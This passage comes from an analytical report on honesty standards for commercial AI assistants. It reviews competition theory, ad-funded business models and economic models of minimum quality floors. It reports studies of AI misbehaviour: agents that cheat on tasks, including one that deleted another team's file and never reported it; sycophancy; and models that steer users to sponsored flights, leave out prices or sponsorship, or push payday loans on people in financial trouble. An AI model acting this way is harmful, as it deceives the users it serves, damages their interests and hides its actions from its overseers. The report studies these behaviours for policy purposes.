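The theory has had little direct testing. It predicts that sycophancy varies by topic, and Cheng and Reshidi cite a finding that models adopt a self-described expert's wrong answer more often in international law than in elementary mathematics. This finding is consistent with the theory, but a simpler explanation would also fit, such as models having higher confidence in their mathematics answers. The theory also treats users' checking habits as fixed and considers only one company's choice, so it doesn't address what happens when a rival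 advertises a more honest assistant.

### When rivals keep each other honest

Competition between self-interested companies can protect users if the companies are biased in different directions. According to *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025), when there is a single user, that user's interests must be roughly a weighted average of the companies' interests. Its example is a doctor who consults assistants made by drug manufacturers, each of which wants to sell its own drug.

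Suppose drug A would give a patient 6 points of benefit and drug B would give 8. Each manufacturer cares about the patient, but also gains 3 points if the doctor prescribes its own drug and loses 3 if the doctor prescribes its rival's.

| Doctor prescribes | Patient's benefit | Value to A's maker | Value to B's maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Drug B | 8 | 5 | 11 |

In each row the average of the two manufacturers' values equals the patient's benefit, because the biases cancel. Suppose both assistants steer the doctor towards drug A. B's maker receives 3 points, but could receive 11 by offering an honest assistant, because the doctor would switch to it. The general argument works the same way. If users are getting worse advice than they could, the weighted average of the companies' values is also lower than it could be. At least one company would then gain by attracting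 users with the better advice, so bad advice can't last.

Even if the companies all aim to serve the user, their models might miss that aim in different directions, because aligning a model is hard. Those errors could cancel too.

The argument fails when every company has the same bias. If both companies gained 3 points whenever a user kept chatting, every weighted average of their values would include that gain, and neither would have a reason to expose the other. The incentive to flatter users so they keep subscribing looks like a shared bias of this kind. Whether commissions create one may depend on who pays them. In the savings example, assistants paid by competing banks might expose each other's bad recommendations, but not if the same bank paid all of them. How assistants behave when advertisers pay their makers is a separate question.

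*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to many users with different interests. If companies can tailor an assistant to each user, a similar condition ensures that every user does about as well as they would with a perfectly aligned assistant that had the information all the companies share. If each company must offer all users the same assistant, this guarantee can disappear. A company may hold back information that would help most users because a few would act on it in ways the company dislikes. Collina and colleagues construct a case in which every company does this and no user learns anything useful.

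They also tested the condition on survey data, treating demographic groups as users and language models as companies. Combinations of models matched each group's opinions fairly well, and more models gave a better match, though some groups were harder to match than others. The result is encouraging about differences in opinion, but it doesn't address commercial motives, because the test didn't measure what companies earn from users' decisions.

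Both theoretical results assume that users try the alternatives and then choose the assistant that serves them best. This is a strong assumption when it comes to honesty. A doctor may learn over many patients which assistant gives good advice, but a person who opens one savings account has little experience to learn from. Competition also serves only the preferences people act on, so if users choose assistants that make them feel understood, companies will compete to do that.

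### How far products differ now

If buyers strongly rewarded good conduct, the worst products should struggle to stay on the market. In December 2026 they were still on sale, and conduct differed widely between products. The security company Gray Swan tests how often AI agents (assistants that carry out tasks) cheat to complete ordinary work. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models in 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that AI companies can't train on them.

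*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
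| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

A floor set at a 10% limit would leave all seven of the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic on sale but remove all four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Measurement error would make a stricter limit harder to apply. Claude Opus 5.5's estimated rate is 4.1%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%, so a regulator with a 5% limit could not be confident that the model complied.

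The ranking is a poor guide to honesty in conversation. An agent that never cheats on a task could still call a bad business plan exciting or recommend a bank that pays its developer. Gray Swan measures some of these problems separately, and one model's scores can differ widely. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 18.6% for cheating, 17.0% for sycophancy and 30.7% for "dark patterns" (manipulative design). The cheating rates also aren't weighted by how many people use each model. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, as Faisal notes.

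A broader test suggests that companies have converged more on being useful than on avoiding harm. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues ran ten models through 48,540 simulated conversations in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. The best and worst models differed by 15.9 percentage points in how often they did desirable things, such as supporting a user's learning, and by 38.6 points in how often they avoided undesirable ones. One would expect this if users notice help more readily than harm. But an AI model did the scoring, the rankings changed with the weights the researchers chose, and companies may differ more on harm simply because they disagree about what counts as harmful.

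Large differences between products don't prove that the market undersupplies honesty. Some buyers may accept more cheating for a lower price or a faster model, and others may check the work themselves. Until recently, though, buyers had little independent information, because most public safety results came from the developers. Gray Swan launched its tracker on 1 December 2026, too recently to show whether customers will leave the lowest-ranked models.

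## What do assistants do when their maker's revenue conflicts with the user's interest?

Competing companies can expose each other's biased answers only if they don't all have the same bias, and by late 2026 several of the largest AI companies earned money from advertisers as well as users. In laboratory tests, most language models favoured a sponsor over the user when their instructions encouraged it. They did so mostly through what they recommended and left out, so a limit on false statements would not cover most of this behaviour.

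### How assistants earn money

Many users pay by subscription. In January 2026 ChatGPT's paid plans cost $8 a month (Go), $20 (Plus) and $200 (Pro), according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT opens ads to 700M users*.

Advertising is newer. OpenAI began showing ads to American adults on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans in February 2026, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). By October it offered ads in 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ad income at $1 billion a year as of August. That is less than $1 a year for each of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users, and about 5% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, which *ChatGPT Shows Ads* gives as $20 billion.

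*Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) reports that Google uses both the question and the generated answer to place ads in AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results. Microsoft sells ads in its Copilot assistant, and Meta uses people's conversations with its AI to personalise ads across its apps.

The third source is commission. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) describes travel agencies such as Booking.com and Expedia, which earn commission on bookings at rates that differ between hotels and airlines, and which now offer AI assistants that recommend trips.

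OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. It says it labels ads, separates them from answers, and keeps them away from topics such as health and politics. Microsoft similarly promises to keep sponsored content separate. It is less clear how OpenAI's promise applies to "business-sponsored agents". The company began testing these with some American advertisers in September, according to *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场，覆盖国家增至89个* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网 based on Reuters.

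Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of ads. OpenAI shows no ads on its Plus, Pro and business plans, but *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports that the company promised only to always offer some ad-free plan. A company that secretly broke such a promise could face a deception claim, but it can change its policy openly.

### Experiments with sponsored flights

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models from seven families in seven kinds of conflict. In the main experiment, a model acted as a booking site's assistant. Its system prompt, the hidden instructions from the application's builder, suggested favouring certain airlines that paid the site commission but did not require it, so the model could still put the user first. A user then asked for help choosing between two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much.

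Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. In a second experiment, the user asked to book with a specific airline that was not a sponsor, but every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. The researchers detected no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers in any of these replies. But when models raised the sponsored flight, they left out its price 21% of the time on average and did not mention the sponsorship 65% of the time.

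In another test, a user in serious financial trouble asked the model for advice. The system prompt contained an instruction to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost, when this was "necessary for the user's benefit".

| Model | Recommended the dearer flight | Left out the sponsorship | Promoted payday lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% | Over 60% |
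| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% | Over 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 95–100% | 0–1% |

The second column covers only replies that brought up a sponsored flight the user hadn't asked about, and its ranges span different users and settings. Claude 4.5 Opus did best on the other two measures and worst on this one, so a single score for conflicts of interest could hide a serious weakness. A booking site could fix this particular weakness by labelling sponsored flights itself, without changing the model.

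The models' recommendations also depended on how well-off the user seemed. On average, they recommended the more expensive flight to 64.1% of users whose messages suggested a well-paid job and to 48.6% of those who seemed poorer. The gap was 57 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus. A regulator who tested only with users who seemed poor would therefore underestimate how often some models steer users toward the more expensive flight.

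These results cover 2025 models under one kind of pressure, a sentence in the system prompt. A company could also train a model on its sales revenue, which might produce stronger or subtler steering. Or it could tell the model to serve only the customer. When Wu and colleagues tried this, most models recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 recommended it more often in most conditions.

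### A replication, and a simple defence

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the more expensive flight 46.9% of the time, and the OpenAI models did so 53.0% of the time.

The researchers then added one sentence to the user's message, asking the assistant to list every flight in a neutral table and pick the cheapest acceptable one. The rates fell to 1.0% and zero. One model, IBM's granite-4.0-micro, still chose the sponsored flight 8% of the time.

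This defence is weaker than it looks. The sentence asks for a table, but it also tells the assistant how to choose, and asking for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table worked almost as well on the open-weight models (2.4%). Naming a criterion is easy when price is the only important difference, but people choosing a pension or a medical treatment often ask for advice because they don't know which criterion to name. The user also has to suspect the problem before trying to prevent it.

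Maier and colleagues tested the sentence only on flights. In their version of the payday-loan test, which included no such defence, the two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. A desperate borrower is unlikely to ask for a comparison, so the researchers conclude that only the model's own safety training protects them.

In the replication, researchers also varied the commission and the user's wealth across 1,200 trials with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% barely changed the model's recommendations, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the share of sponsored recommendations by about 80 percentage points. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in most of their models. In these tests, the steering came from the instruction to favour sponsors, regardless of how much they paid, so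 a legal limit on commissions would have made little difference to the model. It might still make companies less keen to write such instructions.

Both teams used another language model as a judge to classify the replies, and the results depended heavily on the judge and its settings. On the same 1,000 replies, the share classified as recommending the sponsored flight was 47% with one judge, 65% with another and 71% with a third. The first attempt at the replication gave a rate of only 4.7% because the researchers had set the judge's output limit too short for it to finish its verdict. If a law set a limit of 50% without specifying the judge, whether these models passed would depend on which judge was used.

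### Does steering change what people buy?

A biased recommendation does harm only if people follow it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes two experiments, also summarised in *TourMart*, in which 2,012 people chose e-books. The researchers secretly labelled a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Of the people who used a traditional search page, 22.4% picked a sponsored book, close to the 20% expected by chance. When a chatbot promoted the sponsored books, 61.2% picked one, and most did not notice the persuasion.

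Participants could later swap their book for $1. Those who had talked to the persuasive chatbot did not value their choice measurably less than the others. This may be because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so they were as good as the rest on average. But in the savings example, the sponsored account pays less interest.

*TourMart* proposes a way to measure commission steering in a travel assistant. An assistant instructed to maximise commission writes a message recommending a trip. A second message recommends the same trip to the same traveller but states only the total price, the commission rate and any extras. An AI model playing the traveller reads each message and rates how well the trip fits, how much it trusts the message, how risky the trip seems and how urgent the decision feels. A fixed formula turns these ratings into a decision to accept or reject the trip.

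Suppose a traveller with a $2,000 budget accepts a trip only if it seems worth at least $80 more than its price. One trip is actually worth $60 more. If the factual message adds $19 of perceived value, the trip seems worth $79 more than its price and the traveller rejects it. If the sales message adds $55, it seems worth $115 more and the traveller accepts. The formula caps any message's effect at 5% of the budget, which is $100 here.

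In 143 such pairs, 12 travellers accepted the trip only after the sales message and one only after the factual message. The sales message therefore produced a net 11 extra acceptances, or 7.69 percentage points. When a different AI model played the traveller, the effect was 3.5 points, which was not statistically significant on the planned test. A larger sample of 270 pairs gave an effect of 3.0 points, which was significant.

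The paired design is useful because it keeps everything fixed except the message. But we can infer little from the number about real travel sites, because Liu tested only travellers close enough to the threshold for a message to change their decision, and no humans took part. The test also misses steering in the choice of trip, because it compares only two ways of describing a trip the assistant has already picked. A minimum standard for the savings assistant would need a test that compares what it chooses, since the harm there comes from which account it ranks first.

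### What is known about live products

None of these experiments tested a product on the market. Outsiders usually can't see a company's system prompts or commission contracts, and Liu writes that nobody can currently measure whether a particular travel assistant steers its users. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. Those measures are weak evidence about whether ads changed the answers, because most people in the e-book experiments didn't notice the steering.

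Researchers have begun to study real recommendations. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) audits AI-generated product recommendations, and *Ads for Agents* (2026) measures services that supply ads to AI agents through the tools they connect to. These ads raise a further difficulty because the payment may go to the tool's operator and never reach the assistant's maker.

An audit of recommendations can't by itself establish a conflict of interest. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* cites research on models that prefer particular brands or popular products, and on sellers who write web pages to influence AI answers. An assistant might favour one phone for any of these reasons, even if nobody paid its maker. It might also recommend its maker's own products because they appear more often in its training data. Asking the same questions with and without the payment would isolate its effect, but usually only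 the company can run that test. Outsiders could compare answers from ChatGPT's ad-supported and ad-free plans, but any difference might also arise because the plans run different models.

### What a limit on advertising would do

Limiting ads could keep them from corrupting answers, but Ji and colleagues show why it could also make free assistants worse. They model a single company that chooses the answer quality, amount of advertising and price of each plan. Users differ in how much they value quality, and each picks the plan that suits them best.

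In the model, ads make answers less useful, because they bias recommendations or because users trust the assistant less and tell it less. Better answers make ads more valuable, for instance because an assistant that understands a request can match ads to it. A company can therefore profit from improving a free plan.

Improving the free plan also tempts some paying customers to switch to it, so the company must cut its prices to keep them. Ads reduce that temptation by making the free plan less pleasant to use.

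The main example in *Monetizing Intelligence* assumes that the maximum amount of advertising destroys 90% of an answer's usefulness. If quality runs from 0 to 100 and *a* is the amount of advertising as a share of the maximum, the company's best choice of quality for the free plan is

50*a* − 100(1 − 0.9*a*),

or zero if this is negative. The first term is the advertising income from better answers, and the second is the income lost on paid plans. With no limit on ads, the quality is 50 − 10 = 40. If the law limits ads to 78% of the maximum, it falls to 39 − 29.8, or about 9. With a limit of 25% the result is negative, so the free plan offers nothing useful.

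The table applies the model's formulas to this example. The cheap plan is the one designed for a user who values quality more than 40% of people do. Users' total benefit is what the service is worth to them minus what they pay.

| | No limit | Limit of 78% | Limit of 25% | Ban on ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free plan: quality supplied | 40 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Free plan: useful quality after ads | 4.0 | 2.7 | 0 | 0 |
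| Cheap plan: quality supplied | 48 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheap plan: useful quality after ads | 4.8 | 9.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Price of the best ad-free plan | 83.5 | 79.5 | 77.0 | 75.0 |
| Users' total benefit | 3.2 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 4.2 |

The 78% limit is the best of these options for users as a group. The company supplies less quality on both the free and cheap plans, but ads spoil less of it. Overall, the free plan gets worse and the cheap plan gets much better. People on the best plan never see ads and get the same service in every column, but under this limit they pay less because the cheap plan has become a better alternative. The 25% limit is worse than a ban because it removes most of the income that paid for low-end quality while still allowing ads to spoil service in the middle.

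A limit doesn't always help. If ads earn too little to fund a useful plan for every user even without a limit, tightening the limit slightly from that point reduces users' total benefit. The example also assumes very destructive ads, but a labelled box below an answer probably removes far less than 90% of the answer's value. Ji and colleagues don't directly measure how much advertising income rises when answers improve, and the company they model has no competitors. A rival with a good free plan might stop it from cutting quality so sharply.

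### What a floor would have to forbid

A conflict-of-interest floor would restrict the influence of ads on answers, not the number of ads. In the same model, each ad would then do less damage. Suppose a floor reduced the loss of usefulness at the maximum amount of advertising from 90% to 70%, and ads earned as much as before. The company would cut the free plan's quality from 40 to 20, because a less damaged free plan would draw more customers away from the paid plan. The free plan's useful quality would still rise from 4 to 6. Users' total benefit would rise from 3.2 to about 6.2, which is more than under any of the limits in the table.

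But advertisers may pay partly for the steering. If the income from better answers also fell by a fifth, the free plan's quality would drop to 10 and its useful quality to 3, below where it started. Whether a minimum honesty standard helps people on free plans depends on how much advertising income comes from steering, which nobody outside the companies knows.

To change the behaviour in the experiments, a minimum standard would first have to ban any influence of payment on which option an assistant recommends, how it describes the options, or whether it interrupts a user who has already chosen. A rule about rankings alone would cover recommending the more expensive flight, but not the sponsored alternative that every model sometimes raised unasked. The ban would have to cover both instructions and training, and apply to the application builder, such as the booking site that writes the system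 prompt, as well as the model provider. Wu and colleagues argue that websites should be responsible for their own chatbots, because most models behaved better when told to.

A weaker minimum standard could permit paid recommendations if the assistant disclosed the payment. This would address the 65% of cases in which models left out the sponsorship. But Ji and colleagues cite one experiment in which users failed to recognise sponsored recommendations in chatbot answers even with disclosure, and another in which disclosure reduced trust in the assistant. If so, a company that discloses voluntarily loses trust relative to rivals that don't, unless a rule requires them all to disclose.

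Payday loans need a separate rule. Disclosure does little for a person in distress who will take any loan on offer, so a minimum standard would have to forbid assistants from promoting certain products to people they are likely to harm, regardless of who pays for the promotion. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never promoted the lenders, even under instructions that led other models to do so, which suggests that companies could meet such a rule with existing technology.

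Ads shown outside the answer would remain legal under all of these rules. If OpenAI keeps its promise, the minimum standards would change little about ChatGPT's ordinary ads, except that a regulator would have the right to check. The standards would cost more for companies that earn commission on their assistants' recommendations, and some of those companies might start charging users for advice that is now free.

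## How do firms above the floor respond when users can see quality?

Ji and colleagues studied a company with no competitors. When several firms compete for the same users, a floor that binds only the weakest can still affect the others. Depending on the market, the better firms may become more honest, become less honest, or barely change.

Most economic models of minimum standards assume that users know exactly how good each product is. Users of AI assistants know less than that, and hidden quality can reverse some of the results. But when users have full information, a standard can change the products already above it only through competition.

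### Two firms that differ only in quality

In Ronnen's model, each person uses at most one assistant. Someone with taste *t* for honesty gains *t* × *s* − *p* from an assistant of quality *s* and price *p*. Tastes are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Two firms choose their qualities, see each other's choice, and then set their prices. Ronnen allows for many kinds of fixed cost. The figures below assume a fixed cost of *s*²/2 for quality *s*, a case Pezzino (2006) solves in *Minimum quality standards with more than two firms under Cournot competition*.

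People with high tastes choose the better product, people with middling tastes choose the weaker one, and the rest go without. If the better product has quality *s*₁ and the weaker one *s*₂, the firms' best prices are

*p*₁ = 2*s*₁(*s*₁ − *s*₂) / (4*s*₁ − *s*₂) and *p*₂ = *s*₂(*s*₁ − *s*₂) / (4*s*₁ − *s*₂).

Both prices depend on the quality gap, *s*₁ − *s*₂. If the gap were zero, competition would drive both prices to zero and neither firm could recover its costs. One firm therefore chooses a much lower quality than the other. Without a floor, the firms choose qualities of 0.253 and 0.048.

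Now the government sets a floor of 0.08, and the weaker firm improves to meet it. If the better firm stayed at 0.253, the smaller quality gap would cut its price from 0.108 to 0.094. Before the floor, a small improvement would have cost the better firm 0.253 per unit of quality and brought in the same amount. With the rival at 0.08, it still costs 0.253 but brings in 0.260, because it restores part of the gap. The better firm therefore improves to 0.260, where it can charge 0.097.

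The stronger product gets slightly better, and its price falls by about 10%. The weaker product's price rises from 0.010 to 0.015, but its quality rises by a larger percentage. The price per unit of quality falls by about 12% for both products, and some people who went without an assistant now use one.

| | No floor | Floor of 0.08 | Floor just above 0.096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better product's quality | 0.253 | 0.260 | 0.250 |
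| Weaker product's quality | 0.048 | 0.080 | None on sale |
| Better product's price | 0.108 | 0.097 | 0.125 |
| Share of people with an assistant | 79% | 81% | 50% |
| Use-weighted average | 0.185 | 0.200 | 0.250 |
| Population average | 0.146 | 0.162 | 0.125 |
| Users' total benefit | 0.043 | 0.053 | 0.031 |

The better firm also raises its quality, but only slightly. In this model it always has twice as many users as its rival, so its quality carries two thirds of the weight in the use-weighted average. Yet it contributes only about 0.004 of the 0.015 gain in that average. The other 0.011 or so comes from the weaker firm, which the floor forces to improve.

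The better firm's profit falls by about a fifth, so it has a reason to oppose the floor or weaken it. In *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (1998) show that the better firm can weaken the floor by committing to a quality before the government writes the rule. The government then sets a lower floor than it otherwise would, and total welfare falls. An AI company that publishes its own honesty standard ahead of a law could have this effect, whether or not it intends to.

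Ronnen also found that a mild floor helps the weaker firm, because it leads the better firm to raise its quality further. With the costs assumed here, that gain is tiny and disappears with only a slight rise in the floor. At a floor of 0.08, the weaker firm's profit has already fallen from 0.0015 to 0.0009.

### A floor the weaker firm can't afford

At a floor of about 0.096, the weaker firm's profit reaches zero. Above that it leaves the market, and the remaining firm offers a quality of 0.25 at a price of 0.125, which half of the population will pay. The use-weighted average quality rises to 0.250, the highest figure in its row of the table, but users' total benefit falls to its lowest.

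The population average of 0.125 counts people without an assistant as zero. The floor would avoid lowering the average only if whatever those people used instead scored at least 0.072, which is higher than the score of the weaker assistant sold before it.

The weaker firm exits when the floor reaches about twice the quality it would have chosen freely. The same is roughly true of the weakest firm in the three-firm version of the model. The firm's income grows roughly in proportion to its quality while its costs grow with the square, so doubling the quality uses up the profit. Different costs would give a different multiple, so a regulator who knows only the current quality of the worst product can't tell how close its maker is to exiting.

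The better firm may also force its rival out. Pezzino describes an argument by Lutz that, when the floor is near the highest level the weaker firm can survive, the better firm can gain by lowering its own quality slightly. With a floor of 0.095, for example, the weaker firm could just survive if the better one offered 0.264. If the better firm commits to 0.25 instead, competition becomes fiercer, the weaker firm can no longer cover its costs, and the better firm's profit rises from about 0.016 to 0.031. A floor set close to the weakest firm's limit therefore gives the leader a reason to offer less honesty, and the regulator may have intended neither that reduction nor the rival's exit.

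### When users also have favourite styles

In *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards*, the economist Paolo Garella adds tastes for brand or style. Each person has a place on a line from 0 to 1, with one firm at each end, and likes a product less the further away it is. The strength of these tastes, *b*, is how much more someone at one end would pay for the product there than for an equally good one at the other end. Everyone uses one of the two products. Quality again adds only to fixed costs, but it costs the weaker firm more.

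Here, some users prefer each firm's style, so even firms of identical quality can charge *b* more than it costs to serve a user. Because they don't need a quality gap to avoid a price war, the better firm loses its main reason to raise its quality in response to the floor, and its response depends on a different force.

In this model, a firm's incentive to improve quality depends on its market share. An extra unit of quality raises its income by two thirds of its share of users, since a firm with more users can charge more people for the improvement. If quality *s* costs the better firm *s*²/2, its best quality equals two thirds of its share. Qualities are therefore strategic substitutes, meaning that when one firm raises its quality, the other loses users and does best to lower its own. If brand tastes are 0.3 and quality costs the weaker firm 1.5 times as much, the better firm has 66% of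 users and a quality of 0.441, while its rival has a quality of 0.151. A floor of 0.2 makes the rival more attractive, so the better firm's share falls to 62% and its quality to 0.412.

The use-weighted average quality falls from 0.343 to 0.331, mostly because people switch products. If nobody had switched, it would have fallen only to 0.340. They switch because the weaker product now suits them better, and users as a group gain from this floor even though average quality falls. Those who stay with the better firm lose slightly, because its price cut does not quite make up for the lower quality.

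| Strength of brand tastes | Weaker firm's cost multiple | Floor | Better product | Use-weighted average | Users' total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.306 | 0.556 → 0.356 | 0.472 → 0.332 | Falls |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.441 → 0.412 | 0.343 → 0.331 | Rises |
| 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.356 → 0.344 | 0.262 → 0.298 | Rises |

The most worrying example is the one with brand tastes of 0.25, where the better firm's share of users falls from 83% to 53%, removing much of its reason to invest. In the example with brand tastes of 1, people are so attached to a style that few switch. At equal prices, a quality lead of 0.1 would attract only 5% of users, compared with 20% when brand tastes are 0.25. The better firm hardly reacts, and the average rises because the weaker product has improved. When brand tastes exceed about 0.51, every floor that both firms can meet raises the average in this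 model.

A strict floor can also raise average quality where a mild one fails to. With brand tastes of 0.3 and the cost multiple of 1.5, a floor of 0.4 is higher than either firm would choose once its rival had to meet it, so both firms offer 0.4 and average quality rises from 0.343 to 0.400. The weaker firm still makes a profit because some people like its style enough to keep paying for it. But the quality of the best product falls from 0.441 to 0.400.

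Strategic substitution doesn't depend on modeling style as a position on a line. Garella and Petrakis (2004), in *Minimum Quality Standards and consumers' information*, also find it in a model that represents style differently and in which people may use some of each product.

### Quality that costs more with every user

Ronnen and Garella assume that quality adds only to fixed costs. Crampes and Hollander (1995), in *Duopoly and quality standards*, studied the case where quality raises the cost of serving each user. A mild floor again raises both firms' quality in their model, but users of the better product don't always benefit. *Minimum Quality Standards and Collusion* (Ecchia and Lambertini, 1995) says that all users gain if the floor narrows the quality gap enough, and that otherwise only the weaker firm's users do.

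Crampes and Hollander assume that everybody buys. In *Full vs Partial Market Coverage with Minimum Quality Standards*, Ecchia and Lambertini allow people not to buy, and assume that a product of quality *q* costs *q*² per user. They then calculate the floor that would maximise total welfare when people's taste for quality ranges up to 1.

| | No floor | Floor of 0.282 |
|---|---|---|
| Better product's quality | 0.410 | 0.455 |
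| Weaker product's quality | 0.199 | 0.282 |
| Better product's price | 0.227 | 0.249 |
| Weaker product's price | 0.075 | 0.117 |
| Share of people with a product | 62.4% | 58.6% |
| Use-weighted average | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Population average | 0.183 | 0.207 |

The weaker firm's cost of serving one user doubles from about 0.04 to 0.08, and its price rises by more than half. Both averages still go up, but about 4% of people stop using a product. Price is the clearest sign of which kind of cost matters, because a floor makes the better product cheaper when costs are fixed but makes both products more expensive when costs are per user.

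*Low Quality Leadership in Vertically Differentiated Duopoly* (Kuhn 2000) adds a basic benefit that doesn't depend on the regulated quality. This fits assistants well because people use them mainly to get things done. Suppose a basic assistant is worth $10 a month to everyone, a floor adds $2 a month to the cost of serving each user, and a typical user values the extra honesty at $1. If most of the added cost is passed on in the price, that user is worse off with the more honest assistant. Kuhn finds that a floor hurts users as a group when they care little enough about the regulated quality. When the lower-quality firm is also the more profitable one, the floor lowers both firms' profits and total welfare. These conclusions may not hold if users underestimate what honesty saves them, as in the earlier fact-checking example.

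### Three firms, or firms with limited capacity

The economist Carlo Scarpa added a third firm to Ronnen's model in 1998. Pezzino reports that in this version, the middle firm improves to set itself apart from the weakest, which brings it closer to the best. With both rivals catching up, the best firm no longer finds it worthwhile to spend as much on staying ahead, so it lowers its quality a little and the use-weighted average falls.

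Pezzino's figures suggest that this result is less perverse than its reputation. Average quality among users falls because the two weaker products attract more users, including people who had no product before. If users had stayed with their products, the average would have risen, because the improvements in the weaker products outweigh the small cut in the best one. The average across the whole population rises, and so does users' total benefit.

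In the models so far, firms set a price and serve everyone who wants to buy at that price. In other models, firms choose how many users to serve, and prices adjust until that many people buy. *A Dynamic Perspective on Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* suggests thinking of this as firms choosing their capacity and then competing on price. A firm with limited capacity can't take all of its rival's users by undercutting it, so price competition is weaker and firms have less need to differ in quality.

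Valletti's *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (2000) found that a mild floor always reduces total welfare in this setting. With the same tastes and costs as in the first example, the unregulated qualities are 0.252 and 0.090. A floor of 0.12 raises the better product's quality only to 0.253. The use-weighted average quality rises from 0.191 to 0.201, but the share of people with a product falls from 72.5% to 71.6%. Users gain in total, but firms lose more. Pezzino extended this version to three firms. In that case, the middle firm lowers its quality slightly, the best firm raises its quality slightly, and the average rises.

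| Model | What it assumes | Best product | Use-weighted average | Users as a group | Firms' profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronnen | Two firms, fixed costs | Improves | Rises | Gain | Better firm loses |
| *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards* | The same, plus brand tastes | Gets worse | Rises or falls | Gain or lose | Better firm loses |
| Crampes and Hollander | Two firms, per-user costs, everyone buys | Improves | Rises | Usually gain | Better firm loses |
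| Scarpa | Three firms, fixed costs | Gets worse | Falls | Gain | All lose |
| Valletti | Two firms that choose quantities, fixed costs | Improves slightly | Rises | Gain, but fewer buy | Both lose |
| Pezzino | Three firms that choose quantities, fixed costs | Improves slightly | Rises | Gain, but fewer buy | All lose |

The table describes mild floors that every firm can meet. In the models of Scarpa, Valletti and Pezzino, these floors lower total welfare because profits fall by more than users gain. But Pezzino shows that when some of the three firms are foreign, a floor usually raises national welfare, because national welfare excludes profits lost abroad. The exception is when only the weakest firm is foreign. A European government whose citizens mostly use American assistants therefore has more to gain from a floor than the American government does.

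All of these models also assume that firms set prices or quantities independently. A floor makes products more alike, which changes how easily firms can collude to keep prices high. *A Dynamic Perspective on Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* cites work by Häckner in which similar products make collusion easier when the cost of quality is fixed. That could undo the price fall that Ronnen predicts. Ecchia and Lambertini find that when quality instead raises the cost of serving each user, a floor makes collusion harder, provided users value quality highly enough.

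### Which costs would honesty add?

Most honesty training is a fixed cost, because an AI company collects examples of accurate answers, trains the model on them and tests the result once per model. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) similarly treats development as a sunk cost and computing as a cost of each use in its economic model of competing AI providers. A limit on false statements or sycophancy would therefore mostly add fixed costs, as in the models of Ronnen and Garella, unless a company met it by checking every answer.

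A rule against paid influence works differently. A company that gives up a commission loses money on every user who would have followed the recommendation, so the loss grows with its audience. This resembles the per-user costs in Crampes and Hollander, so prices would likely rise. A floor could therefore raise or lower the price of the same assistant, depending on which kind of dishonesty it limits.

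These losses would fall mainly on assistants that depend on commissions, and some might not survive them. The rule would cost a company with an ad-free pledge nothing, but it would remove one way for the company to stand out.

### What happens when the product is free?

In Ronnen's model, the better firm improves because it can then charge more. That incentive disappears when the price is zero, and many people pay nothing for their assistant. If both products were free, everyone would use the better one.

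In reality people use several free assistants of differing quality, which suggests that style, habit or ignorance keeps them from all choosing the best one. Garella's model can cover style with a small change, if we assume that both assistants are free and each earns a fixed advertising income per user. A given improvement then attracts the same number of extra users whatever the rival offers, and each extra user brings in the same income. The better firm therefore has no reason to raise or lower its quality in response to a floor. The weaker assistant improves and no user is worse off. Average quality weighted by use could still fall, because some users would move from the better assistant to its improved rival, but only if the better assistant started with more than three quarters of the users.

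This is probably the best first guess for free plans as long as the floor adds only fixed costs and the weaker firm can afford them. It doesn't apply if the floor also cuts the income per user, because both firms then have less reason to invest in attracting users.

### How much do style and the number of firms matter?

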